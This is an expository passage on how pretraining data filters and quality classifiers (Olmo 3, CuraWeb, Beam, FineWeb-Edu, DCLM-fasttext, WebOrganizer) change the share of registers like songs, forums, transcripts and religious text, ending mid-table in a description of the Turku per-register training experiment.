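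A small hand-labelled sample from HPLT 3.0 avoids classifier error. For *ParsCORE*, Razzaghi, Henriksson and Laippala (2026) labelled Persian pages, starting with about 1,100 chosen at random. These included 28 Lyrical pages (about 2.5%), 12 Spoken, 35 How-to and 43 Interactive discussion. The Lyrical share is five times that in the English table, though the English figure leaves out pages with several labels. Lyrical text can evidently still make up a noticeable share of a corpus after filtering, even if many individual songs are removed.

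Razzaghi and colleagues also rejected 700 pages that had passed HPLT's filters, judging them unfit for labelling. These included lists of headlines, download pages, captions and text without two complete sentences. Filtering rules can therefore let through a good deal of text that human readers reject, even when they remove a readable song because its lines are short.

### Religious text in small languages

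Many of the smaller HPLT datasets contain a lot of religious text. Burchell and colleagues grouped the most common websites in each language by type and found that religious and biblical sites dominated in several African languages.

| Language | Documents in HPLT v2 | Share from religious and biblical sites |
|---|---|---|
| Dyula | 1,390 | 99% |
| Fon | 1,226 | 96% |
| Bemba | 6,136 | 95% |
| Tumbuka | 4,384 | 94% |
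| Sango | 3,161 | 88% |

Burchell and colleagues warn that models trained on such data could become biased towards religious language. The imbalance remains in HPLT 3.0, where biblical sites supply more than half of the documents in up to 25 datasets.

Religious organisations translate scripture into many languages that have few other websites, which probably explains most of this. Sermons in paragraphs and chapters of scripture also pass most of the common rules, which may help. But the high shares do not show that religious text survives at a higher rate than other text, because its share would stay the same if filtering removed the same fraction of everything. Like the rates in AboutMe, the shares also describe websites rather than registers.

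The evidence for English is much thinner. *Suri* (Pham, Sun and Iyyer, 2024), a dataset of long texts for training models to follow instructions, includes religious texts alongside books and blog posts. About a third of its texts came from RedPajama-V2, a large web corpus, after further quality filtering, and another third came from a collection of books. The religious texts may have come from either source. HPLT's finer class for religious blogs and sermons would allow a proper count for English, although it would miss most scripture and hymns.

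## Olmo 3, CuraWeb and Beam: what current pipelines remove and what looser rules keep

Few developers publish their text both before and after filtering, as HPLT did. Some report how much each filter removed, or compare two versions of their rules. Ettinger and colleagues list the removals step by step for Olmo 3, whose rules are close to those of earlier pipelines. The developers of the CuraWeb corpus and of Beam, a large language model that the company Reflection released in 2026, measured how much useful text the standard rules would have removed, and changed the rules. None of the three reports gives figures by register, but the details give some idea of which kinds of writing the changes helped to keep.

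### Olmo 3's removal table

Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, from mid-2013 to the end of 2024, and reduced them to 38.7 billion. The table lists the steps in the order they ran. The last column is calculated from the others and counts only the documents that reached each step.

| Step | Documents removed | Share of the whole pool | Share of documents reaching the step |
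|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | 2.3 billion | 0.9% | 1% |
| Length | 103.4 billion | 40.4% | 41% |
| Symbols and letters | 56.5 billion | 22.1% | 38% |
| Repetition within the page | 32.1 billion | 12.5% | 34% |
| Deletion of lines | 7.1 billion | 2.8% | 12% |
| Language | 6.2 billion | 2.4% | 11% |
| Sentence rules | 9.3 billion | 3.7% | 19% |

The removals add up to about 3 billion more than the difference between the two totals. The published percentages fit a starting pool of about 256 billion, so the last column uses that figure.

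The length rules removed the most documents by far, partly because they ran on almost the whole crawl. The symbol rules removed about half as many, but nearly as large a share of the documents they ran on.

The table counts each document only under the first rule it fails, so it doesn't show how much text a developer would recover by dropping a rule. Suppose that out of 100 pages, 40 are too short and 30 are too repetitive, with 20 pages in both groups. If the length rule runs first, it removes 40 pages and the repetition rule removes 10 more. Dropping the length rule would recover only 20 pages, because the repetition rule would remove the 20 short pages that are also repetitive. The 40% in Olmo 3's table is therefore the most that dropping the length rules could have recovered, and the real figure is probably much lower.

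Testing length first saves computing time because the repetition rules then run on fewer pages. The length rules took 8% of the computing time and the repetition rules 31%.

The language filter ran late for the same reason, so the 40% covers pages in every language. The filter removed only 11% of the documents that reached it. Penedo and colleagues ran theirs early and had lost more than half of their documents by the end of that step. Most pages in other languages had probably already failed one of Olmo 3's earlier rules. For example, a Chinese or Japanese page could count as very short if the software looks for spaces between words. The share of English pages that failed on length could be well above or below 40%.

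Ettinger and colleagues do not give lengths by register. Short forum threads, anecdotes and poems are the most likely to fail, as with other minimum lengths. Most songs and transcripts are long enough to pass, so those that are removed probably fail the symbol or repetition rules further down the table.

The two smaller steps after that could also affect these registers. One deletes lines with too many digits or with stock phrases such as "items in cart", then removes pages with little left. It would probably delete the timestamps from captions and leave the speech, which is an improvement. The other applies sentence rules, removing a page if it has fewer than five sentences or if at least 20% of its sentences look suspicious, for instance because they contain many capitalised words. If the software finds sentences by their closing punctuation, an unpunctuated song or caption file would count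 as one sentence and be removed.

### The rules that CuraWeb dropped and loosened

CuraWeb is a two-trillion-token English corpus from the Chinese company Meituan. Removing exact duplicates and unwanted web addresses left 39.1 billion documents. *CuraWeb* reports that the standard thresholds would have kept 12.7 billion of these (32.6%), while the developers' revised rules kept 34.2 billion (87.3%).

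To decide what to change, they sampled the pages that each rule removed and judged, with a model's help, whether those pages should have been removed. They dropped five rules that were often wrong or risky for specialised text, and loosened three more.

| Rule | Original | CuraWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of words | 50 | 25 |
| Most symbols per ten words | 1 | 3.8 |
| Minimum share of words with a letter | 80% | 26% |
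| Most lines starting with a bullet point | 90% | No limit |
| Most lines ending in an ellipsis | 30% | No limit |
| Minimum median word length | 3 characters | No limit |
| Maximum text length | 10,000 | No limit |

The fifth dropped rule required certain words. It looks the same as Gopher's rule on common words, which the paper lists as kept, so it is unclear what changed. The developers also kept the limits on mean word length and all of Gopher's limits on repetition.

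The maximum of 10,000 is not one of Gopher's rules, and the paper does not give its unit. If the unit is characters, the rule would remove any page longer than about 1,700 words, including a spoken text of average length in CORE. Part of the gap between 32.6% and 87.3% may therefore come from a rule that other "standard" pipelines don't have. Dropping the maximum could have helped long interviews and sermons more than any other change.

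Pages on mathematics, science and code skip the rules. A 300-million-parameter model, trained on half a million pages that GPT-4o labelled, identifies these pages and sends them straight to a later quality filter.

The developers estimate that 90% of the documents their revised rules removed should have been removed. The rules removed 4.9 billion documents, so by that estimate they removed about half a billion by mistake.

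The changes were meant for technical text, but they also help some of the invented samples from the earlier comparison.

| Sample | Gopher rules | CuraWeb's revised rules |
|---|---|---|
| Question with two short replies, 44 words | Remove | Keep |
| Anecdote of 45 words | Remove | Keep |
| Ten-line post with four lines ending in ellipses | Remove | Keep |
| Subtitle file with sequence numbers and times | Remove | Keep |
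| Song with full choruses | Remove | Remove |
| Interview with names on separate lines | Remove | Remove |
| Forum thread with signatures | Remove | Remove |
| Litany with a repeated response | Remove | Remove |

The last four samples still fail the repetition rules, which did not change. An ingredient list without a method would probably fail too, because it has few words like "the" and "of".

The published figures also show that most of the additional pages were not technical. Science, mathematics and code made up at most 22% of the documents that passed the revised rules, or about 7.6 billion. At least 26.6 billion were therefore non-technical, while the standard thresholds would have kept only 12.7 billion documents of any kind. This means the revised rules kept at least 13.9 billion more non-technical documents. Many of them may have been junk, since the quality filter that followed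 removed about 11 billion documents.

### CuraWeb's topic shares and entropy

CuraWeb reports that its revised rules changed the mix of topics only slightly, with the shares of arts, shopping and online communities each falling by between 0.2 and 0.7 percentage points. A small register could still have lost most of its pages. Suppose that arts and entertainment made up 9.5% of a crawl and included all its lyrics pages, which made up 0.5% of the crawl, as in HPLT v2. If the rules removed every lyrics page and everything else survived at the same rate, the topic's share would fall to about 9.0%, a drop within the range that CuraWeb reports.

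They do not give a topic breakdown for the standard thresholds, which would have removed two thirds of the documents and so could have changed the mix far more. Without one, we can't tell whether those thresholds would have removed a similar share of every topic or a much larger share of some.

The developers summarise the mix at each stage by its entropy, a measure of how evenly pages are spread over the topics. If p(k) is the share of topic k, then

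H = −Σₖ p(k) log₂ p(k)

With 26 topics, H is highest, at 4.70 bits, when all have equal shares. The last column below gives 2^H, the number of equally common topics that would have the same entropy, which is easier to picture than H.

| Stage | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of equal topics |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.442 | 21.7 |
| After the rules | 4.419 | 21.4 |
| After the quality filter | 4.428 | 21.5 |
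| After removal of near-copies | 4.427 | 21.5 |
| After removal of pages with similar meaning | 4.417 | 21.4 |
| After the value filter | 4.330 | 20.1 |
| After final sampling | 4.295 | 19.6 |

For comparison, FineWeb-Edu, a corpus that its developers selected for educational value, has an entropy of 3.733 bits, equivalent to about 13 equal topics.

Entropy is a poor guide to which topics a filter removes most heavily. It rose slightly at the quality filter, although that filter removed online communities, games, reference pages and adult content at well above the average rate and removed little about religion or clothing. (Religion is not among the 26 main topics, so it is presumably one of the 105 finer ones.) Entropy can stay level or rise when one large topic shrinks and smaller ones take up its share.

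The paper gives the quality filter's loss as 24.8% in one place and 31.9% in another. The second figure fits the document counts.

The filter scores each page for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and removes it if any score is too low. Most rejected pages failed on form, with garbled text, broken sentences or too much noise. Broken sentences are common in forum posts, which may explain much of the loss of pages from online communities, while sermons and other religious prose consist mostly of complete sentences.

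Songs and captions that pass the rules could still fail the quality filter, for much the same features that the rules target. The scoring instructions describe the lowest-scoring writing as full of serious errors, and their examples include missing punctuation and repetitive content. The model might have learned to make an exception for songs, but the paper doesn't test this.

The value filter scores each page from 0 to 3 for knowledge, education, practical help and reasoning, and removes pages whose scores total 1 or less. A recipe should do well because the scoring instructions give top marks for practical help to clear step-by-step guidance, but a song could easily score zero on all four. The final sampling then favours pages with high totals, and after this step health replaced arts and entertainment as the largest topic. CuraWeb's later stages may therefore remove many of the kinds of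 writing that its looser rules let in.

### How Beam splits the crawl by domain

Beam's developers began with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact duplicates. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, they then divided the pages into five domains before applying any rules to their content. Three classifiers scored pages for mathematics, code and other science or technology, in that order, and each page went to the first domain for which its score was high enough. A language filter split the remaining pages into English and other languages.

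To test whether this was worthwhile, Beam's developers applied the standard Gopher rules to the technical web text they had chosen for training. The rules would have removed between 80% and 88% of the tokens in each of the three technical domains. The total would have been about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of the distinct text in Beam's training data.

These percentages are the share of text passing Beam's own filters that the standard rules would have removed, not the share of all technical pages. The Beam report does not say which rules were responsible. CuraWeb attributes such losses mainly to the rule on letters, which removes pages full of formulas.

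For each domain, Beam's developers built a separate set of rules. A language model scored a random sample of several thousand documents from 0 to 4, following instructions written for that domain. The developers then measured the efficiency of each possible rule F:

e(F) = [q(kept) − q(all)] / r

Here q is the average score, weighted by tokens, and r is the share of tokens that the rule removes. A rule that removes text at random has an expected efficiency of zero. Because q(all) is the weighted average of the kept and the removed text, the formula simplifies to

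e(F) = q(kept) − q(removed)

A rule is efficient, in other words, if the text it keeps scores much higher than the text it removes.

The developers had a program try a large number of rules with one or two conditions and rank them by efficiency. They read some of the documents that the top-ranked rules would remove and keep, then chose one rule, sometimes picking a lower-ranked one or adjusting a threshold. They applied the rule and repeated the process on what was left, until no other rule was efficient enough to justify losing more text.

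This method is much more careful than copying thresholds, but it can still miss a small register. Suppose the text a rule keeps has an average score of 2.1 and the text it removes averages 0.5, so the rule's efficiency is 1.6. If 5% of the removed text were good songs with a score of 3 and the rest still averaged 0.5, the efficiency would be about 1.5. The rule would remain one of the better ones even if it removed every good song in the sample. Reading the removed documents might reveal the problem if the reader came across enough songs and thought them worth keeping.

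The results differ widely between domains. Token counts are in trillions, and the last column is calculated from the first two.

| Domain | Before the rules | After the rules | After quality classifiers | Relative survival under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.48 |
| Code | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 2.22 |
| Other science and technology | 3.99 | 3.38 | 2.29 | 2.28 |
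| General English | 46.96 | 14.87 | 6.69 | 0.86 |

The rules removed 68.3% of general English, compared with 15.4% of science and technology. General English fell from 89% of the tokens in the four domains to 76% after the rules and 69% after the classifiers. Part of this difference is justified, because pages had to look technical to get into the other three domains, and advertising and boilerplate mostly went into general English.

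Songs, recipes, sermons, personal stories and news are also nearly all in general English, where a single set of rules covers them. Forum threads may fall into different domains depending on their subject. A discussion of a Python error probably goes to code, where the rules removed 17.9% of tokens, while an equally good discussion of sourdough goes to general English.

### The case for strict rules

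Strict rules are cheap to run. Ettinger and colleagues spent about $11,300 on their whole filtering run, including scoring pages with quality classifiers, or roughly one dollar per 22 million documents. CuraWeb's developers had to run a neural network over every document before applying their looser rules, which costs more, though they don't report how much.

Strict rules also remove a lot of text that makes models worse. *FLUX* trained 530-million-parameter models on the same crawl after different amounts of filtering and compared their average scores on nine benchmarks.

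| Filtering | Tokens left | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Web address and language only | 42.4 billion | 41.76 |
| With standard page rules | 23.4 billion | 44.24 |
| With standard page rules and line deletion | 21.0 billion | 44.68 |
| FLUX | 27.2 billion | 45.45 |

The standard page rules, which here included C4's word blocklist, removed 44.8% of the tokens and raised the score by about 2.5 points. Switching them off to keep songs would also keep all the junk that the rules remove. Each score comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise, but this gain probably isn't.

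FLUX kept 16.4% more tokens than the standard page rules and still scored higher. It dropped the word blocklist, removed more of the noise by deleting individual lines, and left Gopher's thresholds unchanged. Much of what strict rules remove may therefore be good pages that contain some bad lines, and developers can delete those lines without loosening any threshold.

Two other projects came to a similar conclusion. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites that consist mostly of machine-generated text, started from Dolma's filters, one of which removes a page if more than half of its lines lack closing punctuation. This filter rejected many valid pages because of footers and other boilerplate, so the researchers deleted the unpunctuated lines instead and applied Gopher's rules to what remained. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a corpus of European Portuguese whose developers clean each page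 before applying the rules. Its appendix gives examples of pages that the rules would have discarded without this cleaning, although the rules still removed many of the cleaned pages.

Like C4's line rule, deleting unpunctuated lines can save a forum thread with signatures and buttons but leaves nothing of an unpunctuated song.

In CuraWeb's own experiments, models trained on text from a purely rule-based filter did about as well as models trained on text from the full filtering pipeline, but the full pipeline kept about twice as much. The ratio suggests that the comparison was with the standard thresholds, which kept 12.7 billion documents against 23.2 billion. If so, the strict rules mainly reduced the supply of text, without making the average page worse for training. The smaller supply matters more to a developer who is running out of text than to one who needs only a small corpus.

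### Whether anyone has done this for songs, dialogue or recipes

None of these pipelines sets its thresholds by register, and no other published one appears to do so for songs, dialogue or recipes. CuraWeb exempts pages by topic, and Beam separates technical pages from the rest. Ettinger and colleagues sort pages by topic only after the rules have removed some of them.

Beam comes closest, because its developers had labels for the format of a page as well as its topic. They used them to choose training examples for their English quality classifier and included more of the rare formats. The classifier may therefore have been trained on more lyrics and transcripts than a random sample would have contained, but the developers didn't use the labels to set the rules. The report mentions subtitles only as one kind of noise that they removed from their collection of source code.

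The initial list of measurements for Beam's web pages could favour songs and captions because it includes no general test of whether lines end in punctuation, only one for ellipses. But it does include repeated word sequences and the share of words that are unique, and a song with a long chorus would score badly on both.

A developer could apply Beam's method to registers with few changes. A classifier would pick out pages that look like lyrics, a language model would score a sample of them using instructions for judging lyrics, and the search would find rules that separate real songs from junk. Such rules might count the different lines on a page instead of the repeated ones. The invented song with a four-line chorus has 16 different lines no matter how often the chorus repeats. For interviews, the software could ignore speakers' names when it counts repetition, and for recipes it could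 leave ingredient lines out of the test for short lines.

Classification errors would be one obstacle to exempting pages labelled Lyrical from the repetition rules. By the rough estimate for HPLT v2, about three in ten of these pages could be something else, and the exemption would let those through too. CuraWeb deals with the same risk for technical pages by sending them to its quality filter, but a filter that gives repetitive text low scores would be of little use for songs.

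Developers also have little incentive to try. CuraWeb's ten benchmarks cover mathematics, science, general knowledge, reading and common sense, so better coverage of formulas has a good chance of raising the score, but better coverage of songs has almost none. Beam's developers accept a change to their data if it lowers the model's error in predicting held-out code and web text. Predicting lyrics better would help only in proportion to their share of the held-out text. If that share were 0.5%, as in HPLT v2, a 10% improvement on songs would lower the overall error by only about 0.05%, far too little for the developers to distinguish from noise. *Dolma* concedes in a footnote that "quality filter" is a poor name for these filtering tools because their criteria are ideological.

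## WebOrganizer: how quality classifiers change the mix of page formats

Many pipelines run a quality classifier after the rules, and it removes most of the text that passed them. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) reports how this step changes the mix of page types. The study labelled 200 billion tokens of web text with WebOrganizer and compared the mix before and after selection by two widely used classifiers. WebOrganizer gives each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. The format describes a page's style, intent and venue, which makes it close to a register.

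### How WebOrganizer labels a page

Wettig and colleagues drafted the formats themselves. They had Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large open model from Meta, sort sample pages into them, then revised the definitions after reading the results. The model had trouble telling comment sections from discussion forums, so the researchers merged the two. They kept a separate format for question-and-answer sites such as Stack Exchange. They put recipes under tutorials because they wanted few categories, each of a reasonable size.

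| Kind of writing | WebOrganizer format | What else the format includes |
|---|---|---|
| Songs | Creative writing | Poems, short stories, chapters of novels |
| Recipes | Tutorial | DIY instructions, online lessons |
| Forum threads | Comment section or Q&A forum | Comments below news articles and blog posts |
| Transcripts | Audio transcript | Newspaper interviews |
| Personal stories | Personal blog | Opinions and other posts by individuals |
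| Religious text | None | |

WebOrganizer classes religion as a topic, not a page format. A sermon might count as a transcript, a personal blog or an organisation's news, depending on how the page presents it.

Running the large model on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so Wettig and colleagues trained a 140-million-parameter classifier to imitate it. They trained it first on a million pages labelled by a smaller Llama model, then on 80,000 labelled by the large one. The classifier reads up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 for HPLT's, so it should reach the recipe at the end of almost any food blog post. But it assigns each page only its most prominent format, so it may still label a page as a blog post if the story above the recipe is long enough.

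The small classifier agreed with the large model on 91.8% of pages, and on 80.5% in the format where it did worst. These figures exclude the 21% of pages on which the large model was less than 75% confident, so agreement on all pages is presumably lower. The large model may also be wrong, so the figures don't directly measure accuracy.

The corpus began as 1.64 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. Wettig and colleagues applied the RefinedWeb rules and removed duplicates, which left about 12% of the text. They labelled only the remaining text, so the shares of each format before filtering are unknown. Creative writing made up 1.9% of what remained and transcripts 2.5%. The rules include Gopher's limits on repetition, which probably removed most songs with full choruses, so the remaining creative writing may be mainly fiction and poetry.

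### What the two classifiers kept

The first classifier, from FineWeb-Edu, is a small model trained to rate pages for educational quality. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that its training data was 460,000 pages that Llama-3-70B-Instruct had scored from 0 to 5. The second, DCLM-fasttext, uses words and pairs of adjacent words to recognise text that resembles a reference set. That set consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4 but also includes answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

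For each classifier, Wettig and colleagues took the highest-scoring pages until they had 30 billion tokens, about 15% of the corpus. The table gives each format's share before and after this selection. Relative survival is the share after divided by the share before, calculated from unrounded shares.

| Format | Share of corpus | Share after FineWeb-Edu | Relative survival | Share after DCLM-fasttext | Relative survival |
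|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.7 | 5.4% | 2.9 |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 0.5 | 12.4% | 1.5 |
| Q&A forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.5 | 2.6% | 3.2 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 0.7 | 26.0% | 1.1 |
| Transcripts | 2.5% | 1.7% | 0.7 | 5.1% | 2.0 |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 6.7% | 1.9 | 5.1% | 1.4 |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 0.7 | 3.9% | 0.4 |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 4.2 | 6.9% | 1.9 |

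Multiplying relative survival by 15% gives the survival rate. FineWeb-Edu kept about 63% of the text in knowledge articles (neutral, factual pages such as Wikipedia entries) but only about 8% in comment sections. DCLM-fasttext kept about 43% of creative writing.

Creative writing, comment sections, blogs and transcripts all lost share under FineWeb-Edu and gained it under DCLM-fasttext. A developer who adds a quality classifier could therefore halve the share of forum discussion or raise it by half, depending on which classifier they choose.

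News lost about as much share as blogs and transcripts under FineWeb-Edu, and more than any other format in the table under DCLM-fasttext. In AboutMe, by contrast, the classifiers trained on pages cited by Wikipedia or linked from Reddit strongly favoured news. Of the two baseline registers, only explanatory prose gained share under both FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext.

Recipes may not have gained even though tutorials as a whole did. Pages about food and dining had a relative survival of only 0.4 under FineWeb-Edu and 0.6 under DCLM-fasttext. If the effects of topic and format multiplied, recipes would have a relative survival of about 0.7 under FineWeb-Edu and 0.9 under DCLM-fasttext. These estimates may be too low, because the food topic also includes restaurant reviews and product pages, formats that both classifiers cut. Still, the tutorials that gained most may well have been about science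 or software.

The religion topic gained share, with a relative survival of 1.7 under FineWeb-Edu and 1.2 under DCLM-fasttext. The gain could come from sermons or encyclopedia articles about religion, but the published shares don't separate the two.

### Why a classifier favours some formats

A classifier like DCLM-fasttext doesn't simply pick the pages that most resemble its reference set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal classifier of this kind gives page x the score

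s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) is the probability of the page in the reference set and p_web(x) its probability in the crawl. A page scores well if it is much more typical of the reference set than of the web.

Suppose Q&A pages make up 10% of a reference set and 1% of a crawl, while blogs make up 20% and 23%. If the classifier could recognise only the format, a Q&A page would score 0.10/0.11, or 0.91, and a blog post 0.20/0.43, or 0.47. The Q&A page would rank higher even though the reference set has twice as many blog posts as Q&A pages. This may partly explain why Q&A forums, the rarest format in the table, had the highest relative survival under DCLM-fasttext.

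FineWeb-Edu has no reference set of this kind, but its scores also depend on how a page is written. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation, not the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% or 7% of the pages (the paper gives both figures) rose above the usual threshold of 3.

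The average score rose in all 26 subject areas tested. Some of that increase may be deserved, since a rewritten page can be easier to learn from, and the rewriting model may have added or dropped information by mistake. But the result makes it likely that forum answers score lower because of their style, regardless of what they explain.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to rate 100 pages using the same instructions as the model whose scores FineWeb-Edu's classifier was trained to predict. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of a similar Llama model. The gap is probably smaller for typical pages, because the researchers had chosen pages whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting.

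Beam's developers, who used similar format labels to train their own classifier, also disagreed with these classifiers about quality. *Beam Model Technical Report* compares FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext with a language model's quality labels on a sample of ordinary web pages. Given one page labeled worth keeping and one labeled for discarding, FineWeb-Edu ranked the page worth keeping higher 66% of the time and DCLM-fasttext 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

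### What a format label hides

A format's share of the data can stay the same while the pages within it change. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) used WebOrganizer's labels on about 3.7 million documents from Dolma and scored passages for features of storytelling with a trained model. Creative writing, personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections scored high on one of these features, the degree to which a passage presents events through someone's perspective.

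All four formats lost share under FineWeb-Edu, and user reviews fell to about a tenth of their former share. Of the four, DCLM-fasttext reduced only the share of user reviews. FineWeb-Edu therefore probably reduces the amount of first-person experience in a corpus, although neither study measured this directly.

Pages within a format differed almost as much as pages in general, with the spread of scores within a format averaging 89% of the spread in the whole sample across formats and features. Creative writing varied slightly more than the whole sample, while software documentation varied much less. DCLM-fasttext could therefore have removed many personal stories, such as accounts of a parent's illness, and still produced the 1.1 for blogs if it selected advice posts in their place.

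### How much of the benefit comes from the mix

A quality classifier changes the share of each topic and format in a corpus, and it selects particular pages within them. Wettig and colleagues separated these effects by measuring the mix each classifier produced, then filling the same shares with random pages from the corpus. If the improvement came only from the mix, a model trained on the random pages would do as well as one trained on the classifier's selection.

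They trained models of about 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy over nine benchmarks.

| Training text | Average accuracy | Share of the classifier's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random pages from the corpus | 51.6% | |
| Selected by FineWeb-Edu | 54.2% | 100% |
| Random pages, FineWeb-Edu's formats | 52.5% | 33% |
| Random pages, FineWeb-Edu's topics and formats | 53.8% | 84% |
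| Selected by DCLM-fasttext | 55.1% | 100% |
| Random pages, DCLM-fasttext's formats | 52.0% | 16% |
| Random pages, DCLM-fasttext's topics and formats | 52.8% | 35% |

Matching both topics and formats recovered 84% of FineWeb-Edu's gain, so most of that classifier's benefit on these benchmarks came from changing the mix of topics and formats, such as including more science and more encyclopedia articles. DCLM-fasttext's advantage came mainly from choosing better pages within each group, at least as measured by these benchmarks.

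The percentages are less precise than they look because the gains are small. If the score for random pages with FineWeb-Edu's topics and formats were off by half a point in either direction, the 84% could be anywhere from 65% to 104%. The same error would put DCLM-fasttext's 35% between 20% and 49%, still below FineWeb-Edu's range.

The average also doesn't show that some scores fell. FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 62.2% to 71.9%. But it lowered accuracy on HellaSwag from 57.5% to 56.0% and on Social IQa, which asks about everyday social situations, from 49.9% to 47.9%. DCLM-fasttext improved eight of the nine scores. None of the nine benchmarks tests whether a model can write a song or follow a long conversation.

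### The rise in perplexity

Wettig and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted about a billion tokens held out from the corpus. The model trained on random pages had a perplexity of 12.1, which means its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 12.1 equally likely tokens. Perplexity was higher for the models trained on pages selected by FineWeb-Edu (14.7) and DCLM-fasttext (14.0).

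Models trained on the selected pages thus have higher perplexity on ordinary filtered web text, meaning they predict it less well. Some increase is expected, because the random pages came from the same pool as the test text. The test text also includes product pages, spam and lists of links, which few developers would mind a model predicting badly. Wettig and colleagues don't report perplexity by format, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from blogs, threads or fiction.

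Randomly chosen pages matching FineWeb-Edu's mix gave a perplexity of only 12.9, and pages matching DCLM-fasttext's mix gave 12.5. On the logarithmic scale that training uses, the change of mix accounts for about a third of the rise under FineWeb-Edu and a little over a fifth under DCLM-fasttext. The rest comes from the choice of pages within each topic and format. The blog posts and threads that a classifier keeps must therefore be unusual, and the table of shares understates how much the classifier changed the text.

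Nait Saada and colleagues found something similar with other reference sets. Stricter selection generally improved their models' accuracy on ARC-Easy, but with several reference sets it eventually made the models worse at predicting the reference set itself. They also found that training on higher-scoring text generally didn't help a model predict lower-scoring text, as one might hope it would if the higher-scoring text were simply cleaner. Training on better essays is therefore unlikely to make up for a shortage of ordinary comment threads.

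For a developer with a fixed budget, the higher benchmark scores may still be worth the worse predictions, but more computing power could change that. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* describes training models of different sizes on 670 million tokens of unfiltered crawl and on filtered versions of it, repeating the text many times. The smallest models did better with filtering, but those with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered crawl, even though the test text came from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a synthetic corpus.

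That experiment used a tiny pool. The experiment's developers estimate that beating the RefinedWeb rules on a crawl of 240 trillion tokens would take at least 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly four billion times the 2.5 × 10²⁰ or so used in one of the training runs by Wettig and colleagues.

### Setting the mix on purpose

A developer can also choose the mix directly. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 models of 50 million parameters each on random mixes of formats. They then fitted a statistical model to predict how well a language model trained on a given mix would score on HellaSwag and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They searched for the mix with the best predicted scores, did the same for topics, and combined the two mixes.

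| Selection of pages | Accuracy without the chosen mix | Accuracy with it | Perplexity without it | Perplexity with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.6% | 54.6% | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 54.2% | 56.2% | 14.7 | 13.8 |
| DCLM-fasttext | 55.1% | 56.1% | 14.0 | 13.7 |

Combining the chosen mix with either classifier improved results and lowered perplexity. Randomly chosen pages in that mix gave slightly higher scores than FineWeb-Edu's selection and raised perplexity much less.

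The mix cut some smaller formats even more sharply, with creative writing falling from 1.9% to 0.3% of the text and transcripts from 2.5% to 0.1%. It raised tutorials from 3.6% to 20.3% and academic writing from 2.7% to 16.9%. The search for the best mix for HellaSwag alone cut transcripts only to 1.2% and raised blogs to 31.5%, so the best mix depends heavily on the test.

Overall perplexity barely reflects such losses, as with Beam's held-out text. If a model's perplexity doubled on creative writing and transcripts, which together make up 4.4% of the corpus, and nothing else changed, overall perplexity would rise only from 12.1 to about 12.5.

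Wettig and colleagues' method of combining the mix with a classifier could also protect small formats. They first fixed how many tokens to take from each combination of topic and format, then took the highest-scoring pages within each, so a transcript was ranked only against other transcripts on the same topic. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues divide pages by topic and then into 20 quality levels, but not by format, so a transcript is still ranked against encyclopedia articles.

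With both labels, a developer could hold transcripts at 2.5% of the corpus and keep only the best 15% of them. Wettig and colleagues do not report testing this.

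## The Turku experiment: training models on one register at a time

Which registers a filter removes matters more if they affect a model differently. To test whether they do, Myntti and colleagues at the University of Turku in Finland trained a separate language model on each register in HPLT v2 and compared the models on standard benchmarks. The model trained on news, which passes most filter rules easily, performed slightly worse than those trained on transcripts or forum threads.

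### How the experiment worked

The researchers trained 19 models, each with 1.71 billion parameters, on about 100 billion tokens apiece. They trained nine models on one main register each and three on narrower sets (news, descriptions of a thing or person, and pages labelled both How-to and Informational). They trained another five on mixtures of registers and two on random samples of HPLT v2 and FineWeb for comparison. The architecture and settings followed those of FineWeb's own tests.

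The researchers used the deduplicated version of HPLT v2 instead of the cleaned one because cleaning might have affected some registers more than others. The deduplicated version also had more text in the rare registers. They removed only pages of up to 200 characters and a few extremely long ones.

A drawback of this choice is that uncleaned forum pages may contain more junk than uncleaned encyclopedia articles. If so, the discussion model's score is a less reliable measure of how useful good forum threads are for training.

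All nine benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. PIQA tests physical reasoning, WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge. OpenBookQA, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge cover science, and MMLU covers 57 subjects. The other two are HellaSwag and Social IQa (SIQA).

### The ranking of the registers

The table gives the final scores. Guessing would average about 31% over the nine benchmarks and 25% on MMLU.

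| Training text | Tokens available | Average score | MMLU (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages both How-to and Informational | 70 billion | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Random sample of HPLT v2 | | 45.7% | 30.7% |
| Description (part of Informational) | 781 billion | 45.2% | 31.0% |
| Opinion | 416 billion | 44.7% | 29.8% |
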